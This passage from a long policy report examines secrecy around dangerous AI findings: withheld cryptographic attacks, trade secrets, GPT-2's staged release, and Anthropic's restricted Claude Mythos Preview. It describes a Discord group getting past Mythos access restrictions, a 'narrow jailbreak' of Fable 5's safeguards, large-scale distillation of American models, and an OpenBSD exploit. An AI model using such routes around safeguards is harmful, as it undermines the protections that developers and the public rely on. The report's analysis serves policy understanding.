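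The case for a pause depends on how an adversary is most likely to get the result. A pause makes sense if only the best American models could find the method and their developers cannot keep it safe, because a method that nobody has found cannot be stolen. If a foreign laboratory would find it within a year anyway, a pause mostly deprives the United States of warning. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that rediscovery is likely, although they have similar models and may have tried similar ideas. Outsiders took four years to repeat Cocks's discovery and 16 to repeat IBM's, but they did not have AI.

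### Why replacing an algorithm takes years

Changing an encryption method requires both ends of a connection to support the new one, whereas a browser can be patched on its own and still connect to every website. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old method, including in equipment and software it bought. It then has to get updates from each supplier, test them together, and issue new keys and certificates. Until its partners have done the same, it often has to keep supporting the old method, and an attacker may be able to force a connection to use it.

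The new methods also produce larger signatures. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420, and one from the smallest version of another standard that avoids lattices takes 7,856. A laptop can handle this easily, but a smart card or an old industrial controller may not have enough memory.

Some devices cannot change at all. Many check that an update comes from the manufacturer with a public key stored permanently in the chip. An attacker who can forge the manufacturer's signature can install anything, and the manufacturer cannot safely send a fix through the same channel. The NSA therefore told operators to prioritize these signatures and plan to replace hardware, according to MeriTalk.

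The official deadlines reflect these difficulties. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Britain still asks large organisations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant methods in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

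A 90-day disclosure deadline would be far too short for a mathematical result that weakens encryption, and hard to apply because no single vendor owns RSA. The best preparation is to build systems whose owners can quickly swap one algorithm for another, which engineers call cryptographic agility. Hybrid systems, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, help if the replacement has a weakness of its own.

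### Whom does the secrecy protect?

Keeping the methods secret gives organisations time to switch to new encryption. It may also be the only protection for messages that adversaries have already recorded. Intelligence agencies store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and switching doesn't protect those stored copies.

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, migration to new encryption takes four, and adversaries will have a working attack in eight. A message they record today will be readable for the last two of its ten years, and one they record just before migration ends will be readable for six. If secrecy delays the attack by three years, today's message is safe and the later one is readable for three years. If full disclosure leads everyone to migrate in two years but doesn't change the date of the attack, today's message is still readable for two years and the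 last vulnerable one for four. In this invented case, delaying the attack protects recorded messages better than speeding up migration. Fast migration matters more for signatures, because a forged signature is mainly dangerous to systems that still accept the old method.

But the secrecy also makes it harder to persuade people to migrate. *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), published the day before the NSA's warning, argues that quantum computers have never done anything useful and that the panic was irresponsible. A reader who agrees has little reason to spend money on protection against them. If the withheld attacks run on ordinary computers, that reader has a much better reason to act but doesn't know it. A hospital with a small budget would also like to know whether to replace RSA or elliptic curves first, and whether longer keys would be enough for now.

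The government's advice also comes from the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. The NSA knows about the weaknesses and most of its targets don't, so it could exploit them until those targets migrate from the vulnerable encryption. A request to confine further research to teams in close contact with the agency would strengthen that advantage. Some critics also see Dual_EC as a reason to doubt the agency's recommendations.

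The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the NSA created Dual_EC itself, whereas academics from several countries designed ML-KEM and ML-DSA in an open competition, and many others tried to break them. The agency is also urging people to abandon the older methods, which shortens the time in which it could exploit a weakness in them. If it had mainly wanted to spy, it could have said nothing, as it did about differential cryptanalysis. These are reasons to trust its advice to migrate, but they don't show that the agency needs control over the research.

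### Proving a result without revealing it

Google had already tried to answer the complaint that outsiders cannot check a secret result. Around the start of April 2026, it announced a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. It estimated that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. Google withheld the circuit, which is the list of operations the quantum computer would carry out. As Aaronson explains in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, it instead published a zero-knowledge proof that such a circuit exists.

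A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them why. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. If you can see the colours, you can always tell whether the balls changed places. Someone who was bluffing would be right only half the time, so their chance of getting 20 answers right in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 right answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but hasn't learned which is red.

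Modern zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computer program accepted a hidden input. Here, the program checks a circuit and measures its size. Everyone can read the program, but only the prover sees the circuit, so the proof is only as reliable as the program. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company used errors in Google's code to produce a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, without any quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Outsiders could find the errors because Google had made the code public and kept only the circuit secret.

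OpenAI and Anthropic could try something similar. If the attack takes little enough computation to run, they could publish the factors of a large number that nobody else can factor, which would prove that they have a method without describing it. If the attack is worked out only in theory, they could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that they have a computer-checked theorem stating how many steps it needs. Either would reveal roughly how serious the weakness is, which would help defenders decide what to replace first. It would also encourage rivals to look for the weakness, but they already know there is one to find.

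Biologists needed the secret botulinum sequence to develop an antitoxin. Most defenders of encryption don't need to know how an attack on RSA works, because the replacement already exists. But a proof that RSA is weaker would not show that the replacement is safe from the same ideas. To check that, cryptographers would have to read the method and try to extend it to lattices, which the replacement is based on. Anthropic let outside cryptographers examine its lattice papers before publication, and the companies could let a similar group study the withheld findings in confidence.

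## Is trade secrecy a precedent for keeping AI methods private?

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their December findings because attackers might use them. AI companies also keep secret how they build their models, much as manufacturers have long guarded their recipes and processes. The law helps companies protect such secrets from thieves, but that protection depends mainly on whether the secret is worth money, not on whether publishing or keeping it would hurt anyone.

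### What the law protects

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or engineering information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. An AI company's training methods and model weights could both qualify.

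The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who gets it by theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying or breaking a promise of confidence. But the statute expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so the owner has no remedy against a competitor who buys the product, takes it apart to work out how it was made, and copies the process.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish a description that would let a skilled person make the invention. In return, the inventor can stop everyone else, including people who invented it independently, from using it for a limited time. American patents used to last 17 years from the date of grant, and now generally last 20 years from the date of application.

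In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could protect the secrecy of an invention that its owner could have patented. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought that hardly anyone with a patentable invention would choose trade secrecy, because it gives weaker protection than a patent. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but doubted this prediction, because a trade secret, unlike a patent, can last for ever. His doubt seems especially apt for AI, since a company can use a training method for years inside its own data centres, where no competitor can reverse-engineer it.

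Burger also argued that legal protection for secrets makes their owners share them more. Without it, an owner would tell only a few well-paid employees and would hesitate to license the secret to another manufacturer. For the same reason, an AI company may be more willing to show its methods to outside reviewers who are legally bound to confidentiality.

### The Chamberlen forceps

Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631, probably invented the obstetric forceps, according to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*. He came from a family of surgeons and physicians who fled religious persecution in France and settled in England in 1569. The forceps have two blades that grip a baby's head to help deliver it when labour stalls. Without them, a blocked labour could last for days and the baby almost always died. The usual last resort was to pull the baby out with hooks.

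The Chamberlen family kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than 100 years. *Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025) describes how they arrived in a decorated carriage with a large carved box, shut the relatives out of the room, dimmed the lights, blindfolded the mother and worked under a blanket. These precautions prevented reverse engineering because nobody outside the family saw the instrument.

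They knew how much other people needed it. Peter's nephew, also called Peter, wrote a petition to the House of Commons lamenting the deaths that ignorant midwives caused. According to Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the younger Peter hinted that he would disclose a safe method if Parliament paid him. In 1670 his son Hugh went to Paris to sell the secret and tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician. The woman had rickets, which can deform the pelvis. Hugh failed, ruptured her uterus and killed her.

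Hugh left France without selling the secret, and in 1672 he published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook. In the preface he criticised the use of hooks and said that his family had a better way. *A Grip on the History of Forceps in Medicine* quotes his refusal to apologise for "not publishing the Secret". The book was a good advertisement, and according to Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, Hugh then acquired a large practice and made a fortune.

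The Chamberlens tried and failed to get a patent relating to midwifery in the 1680s, according to the University of Houston. Hugh is thought to have sold the secret in the Netherlands in the 1690s, but the sale did not make it public. The museum names the Dutch obstetrician van Roonhuysen as the probable buyer. He had a delivery instrument of his own, and people who knew the secret of that instrument profited from it for nearly a century.

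The design of the forceps leaked in the early 18th century and was common knowledge by the 1730s. The obstetrician Edmund Chapman wrote in 1733 that many people then living owed their lives to the forceps, according to O&G Magazine's *Tools of the trade*. Once the design was known, other doctors improved it throughout the century.

Nobody has counted the mothers and babies whom forceps might have saved while the design was secret. Publishing it would not have saved them all, because forceps took skill to use and spread slowly even after the design was public. The earliest evidence of the secret points to about 1630. As a rough comparison, a 17-year patent granted then, with a full description, would have let anyone make forceps from about 1647, more than eighty years before the design became common knowledge.

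Keeping the forceps secret caused harm, whereas the concern about the H5N1 papers was that publishing them could. The closest equivalent to the forceps in AI is a technique that makes models safer. A company that keeps such a technique to itself may gain an advantage while its competitors' customers use less safe models.

### How long industrial secrets last

The dispute in *Kewanee* shows how quickly a secret can reach a competitor. Harshaw Chemical began growing synthetic crystals for radiation detectors in 1949. It took the company until 1966, and more than $1 million, to grow one 17 inches across, which nobody else had done. Some of its former employees formed or joined Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969. Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970, about eight months later.

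The employees had signed agreements not to disclose what they learned. The trial court found that they had used secret information, and forbade them to disclose or use 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed. But by then the competitor had already made the crystal.

One lawsuit can't show how long industrial secrets usually last, since cases reach court mainly when a secret has leaked. But the number of people who know a secret matters. If each of them had a 5% chance every year of taking it to a competitor, independently of the others, a secret shared by four relatives would have an 81% chance of lasting a year and a 13% chance of lasting ten. A secret shared by 100 engineers would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even one year. The Chamberlens kept their secret longer than these odds suggest because anyone in the family who talked would have lost money.

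The law can't fully prevent this kind of leak. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, model instructions for juries in the western United States, information that an employee has memorised can be a trade secret, but the employee's own skills are not. When an engineer tells a new employer that an experiment isn't worth running, it is hard to say which she is using. Outright theft is easier to recognise. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

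Open-weight AI models trail closed ones by a few months, which gives a rough idea of how long secret methods stay useful. The developers who catch up may have found different methods, so the original secrets can still be intact even though they no longer keep the ability scarce.

### How AI labs stopped publishing their methods

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that GPT and most other language models use. Anyone could read the paper, and OpenAI built its business on the idea.

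OpenAI was much less open about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used, the training data and the training method. It gives two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said OpenAI's secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would be an important reason in future, when models could do more harm. Fortune (2023) reported that he told The Verge that same week that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share so much, because AI would eventually be extremely powerful.

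Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave safety as the main reason for moving away from open-source releases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open source strategy and dwindling lead*. He was explaining why OpenAI released fewer models openly, while Sutskever was explaining what a paper left out, so they were partly talking about different things. Sutskever's answer is more convincing for GPT-4 because he admitted to a motive that didn't make the company look good.

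Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became more secretive too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

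Six months is long enough to turn an idea into a product, and none of these reports links the delay to a defence that someone needed time to build. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the laboratory held back work that showed Google's models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The unflattering results about Google's models would not have shown competitors how to build anything, but they would have helped customers choose between products.

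Google was also slow to publish safety information. In 2024 it promised to report publicly on its models' risks, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

AI companies still published a lot in 2026, but much of it described what their models had done. Anthropic, for example, published its attack on HAWK and its lattice papers, and other cryptographers could check these results without knowing how Anthropic had trained the models that found them. At Google, most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved from that work, on predicting the shapes of proteins, to other work within a year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*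 reports this, citing a July 2026 *Financial Times* analysis that described an overhaul of Google's research strategy.

### Secrecy without a product

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, also stopped publishing most of its work, although it had nothing to sell. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then ran the institute, announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected benefit to safety.

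Soares worried that research meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which results would do so. He thought the institute should share its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which controls errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds but doesn't make computers any faster. But if they were more like probability theory, which can't itself recognise a cat in a picture but helped people invent the programs that can, publishing them might speed up dangerous AI, perhaps five or ten years later.

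He also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas because any insight there might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and decide later whether to release it.

Soares listed substantial drawbacks to the policy. The institute would find it harder to recruit, get criticism from outside scientists and work with others on the same problems. It would also find it harder to raise money, because donors could not see what they were paying for. A company gains customers by keeping a good method secret, but the institute expected to lose donations, which makes the safety motive much easier to believe.

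The precedent of trade secrecy doesn't show that the policy of keeping AI methods private was right. Soares wrote that secrecy would spare researchers the pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience, but that pressure is one way scientists discover they are wrong. He also conceded that the ideas were of little practical use to most AI researchers at the time, which weakens the case for hiding them, though he was concerned with the effects they might have years later.

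### Distillation as reverse engineering

To distil a model, called the "teacher", a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a second model, the "student", to give similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. This process doesn't reveal the teacher's weights or how its makers trained it.

To imitate an answer, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

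−Σ log *p*(*yₜ*)

where *yₜ* is each token (a word or part of a word) in the teacher's answer, and *p*(*yₜ*) is the probability that the student gives to it after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. If the student gives a token a 10% chance, that token adds about 2.3 to the total. Once training has raised the chance to 90%, it adds only about 0.1. After enough examples, the student also tends to answer new questions of the same kind more like the teacher.

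Distillation doesn't always take many examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models further. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, cites this work among more than 300 documents. It notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

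Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the software company Databricks, compared distillation to carmakers buying one another's cars to examine the engines (Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*). Trade secret law allows carmakers to do this. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, however, agree to terms that restrict using the models' answers to build a competing model. Someone who breaks those terms may be breaching a contract without stealing a trade secret. But trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a developer who uses false accounts has a weaker defence than a carmaker who openly buys a rival's car.

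On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory also described how the companies had disguised their requests.

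When the White House made similar accusations in the spring, China's embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators were more conciliatory. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

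People disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. The three agencies called it "the core" of the six companies' strategy, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason", according to Just Security. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice.

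A few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the trillions used to train a large model, but the Shanghai example suggests that a small number of good answers can be useful late in training. A fair test would compare the same model trained with and without the American answers. The Chinese companies could run such a test, but would have little reason to publish it if it showed that the answers mattered a lot. American companies and officials have an interest in blaming distillation for their shrinking lead.

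Distillation makes secrecy about methods less valuable, because competitors can train their models on the answers a company sells even if its training process stays secret. The Chamberlens could hide the forceps under a blanket, but an AI company has to show customers its answers. Its main protection is to restrict the product. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it protected its intellectual property partly by choosing carefully which advanced capabilities to include in released models. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has withheld a capability for this reason or because it is dangerous.

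### How far the comparison goes

AI companies behave much as one would expect of firms protecting trade secrets. They became more secretive as their models became more valuable, they object when competitors copy the results, and they still publish findings that bring prestige without revealing how to build the models.

Trade secret law was not designed to protect the public from dangerous knowledge. The owner of a dangerous secret may publish it or sell it to almost anyone, unless another law, such as export control, forbids it. A competitor who discovers the same thing independently may publish it too. The law also protects a secret for as long as it is valuable, whether or not the danger has passed, and it can protect secrets that the public needs to know.

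Some precautions that a company takes to protect its commercial interests can also protect the public. Limiting how many employees know a method makes it harder for a competitor or a hostile government to get it, and tight security helps to prevent the theft of model weights. Commercial and safety interests differ most clearly over safety techniques and test results, which a company worried mainly about danger would usually want other developers to have. It could share the sensitive parts under confidentiality agreements, which trade secret law already enforces.

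## What happened when AI developers held models back?

OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April 2026. Both companies feared misuse and wanted to give others time to prepare. But two students released their own copy of GPT-2 after about six months, and anyone could buy access to an OpenAI model with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's little more than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

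### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

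OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many groups did so at first and give people time to discuss what to do. In February it promised only to say more in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published the second of four versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
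|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Cornell University, one of four partners that studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. The Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognise the model's text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes long negotiations over the legal agreements, which allowed only non-commercial research.

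Some of the partners' results were worrying. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. If a million articles included 10,000 synthetic ones, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both real and synthetic articles would catch 9,500 of the synthetic ones but wrongly flag 49,500 real ones.

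Solaiman and colleagues also watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation campaigns. They saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but found nobody who had written code to do it. Most of the people in these discussions seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussions, which would make the announcement an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

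By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size copy, and the company concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. That same month, however, two graduate students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. As with Joliot in 1939, one group's decision to publish was enough to undermine the restraint of the others.

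OpenAI released the full model in November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it pointed out that readers found the text only slightly more credible than the August version's. That increase was 0.19 points, but the total increase since May was 0.84, so comparing the model only with the previous release somewhat understated how much credibility had risen.

### Was it worth withholding?

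Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and of denying the model to academics who could not afford to train one themselves. Robert Frederking of Carnegie Mellon University told Slate that people wondered what an embargo achieved "when everybody else can figure out how to do it anyway". David Bau of MIT agreed that one pause would change nothing in the long term, but thought OpenAI deserved applause for drawing attention to the problem. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

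The critics were mostly right about GPT-2 itself. Withholding it delayed public access to a full-size model by about six months, and there is no sign that the delay prevented any harm. After August, withholding it offered even less protection, because anyone could download the Brown students' copy. But in February nobody knew how many people would try to misuse the model, and OpenAI learned something about that by releasing the small versions first.

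Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set an example for future projects, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In a staged release, the developer chooses who gets early access, so outside testers may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

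### Why developers turned to safeguards

For the next few years, most developers released their models and tried to make them safe to use. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and then launched ChatGPT to the public. Before a release, companies hired people to try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model, a practice called red teaming. They also trained models to refuse dangerous requests and published "system cards" describing the tests.

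After GPT-2, AI developers had reasons to sell access to their models instead of withholding them. The harms that OpenAI feared had not appeared, and outsiders had copied the model anyway. By running a model on its own servers, a company can let people use it without publishing the weights, and can cut off customers who abuse it. The revenue probably mattered at least as much.

Staged release of weights proved hard to control too. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

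Two of the people behind the GPT-2 decision, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's research director, and Clark had been its policy director.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it work alone. They ran many copies of the model at once, each concentrating on a different file, and used a final copy to discard trivial reports.

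The clearest comparison with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and they had a working exploit by morning.

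The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could give a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the same number as both too low and too high. It would then delete the only entry in a list, try to write to the missing entry, and crash. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

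The model gained this skill through general improvements in programming and reasoning, without specific training from Anthropic. Every other leading developer was trying to make the same improvements, which was a reason to expect a short head start.

Outsiders could not yet check most of the evidence or judge how serious most of the flaws were. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so Carlini and colleagues described only a few and published hashes of reports on some of the others, with the reports to be released after repairs. The claims had some independent support. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, which became the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human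 expert about 20 hours.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division, the network and chip suppliers Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

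That was five times the price of Opus, as Mint pointed out, and Anthropic also benefited if people thought its model was far ahead of its competitors'. Mint still found the warning credible, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined. It added that the project could anger the US government, which keeps some software flaws secret to use against adversaries. If Glasswing's partners repaired those flaws, American agencies could no longer exploit them.

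A small group on the chat service Discord, which collected information about unreleased models, got past the restrictions on Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarises. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this member's access and guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices (Fortune, 2026). The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, though not for cyberattacks.

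Nobody is known to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut intruders out once it found them. But the episode shows how hard it is to restrict a model that about 50 organisations use. Adding partners gets more software fixed but also makes a breach more likely.

### What the defenders fixed

In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had with Opus 4.6.

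Progress was slower in open-source software that no one in the programme owned. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who were known to have patched 75. Most of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average. Companies using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They could fix the flaws themselves, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

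On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### The public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It gave vetted users Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. When a customer asks Fable 5 for help with certain work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request automatically goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some requests that could help a competitor distil the model go there too, so the mechanism protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

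Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. But by the company's own account, outside testers and the US and British governments had already spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests.

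On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government's letter gave no details, so only Anthropic's account is public.

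The alleged jailbreak also shows why safeguards against hacking are hard to design. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also hinder the defender, and many Fable customers were already complaining that its filter was too broad.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, DW reported. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list of partners with a programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

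### How long the head start lasted

AISI published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 succeeded on expert-level tasks 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

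The table gives results from the 32-step simulated attack, with ten attempts for each model.

| Test published | Model | Who could use it | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Chosen organisations | 3 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Any customer | 2 |
| By 22 May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Chosen organisations | 6 |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 |

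Ten attempts are too few to show that a model that succeeds three times is better than one that succeeds twice. The newer version of Mythos Preview was more clearly ahead. AISI found that it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. Anthropic was therefore still improving its model while others caught up with the version it had announced.

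OpenAI also kept safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and partners. Attackers who bought the public version still had to get past the safeguards and avoid notice. With an open-weight model, they can remove the safeguards and work in private, so it matters more how long open-weight models took to catch up.

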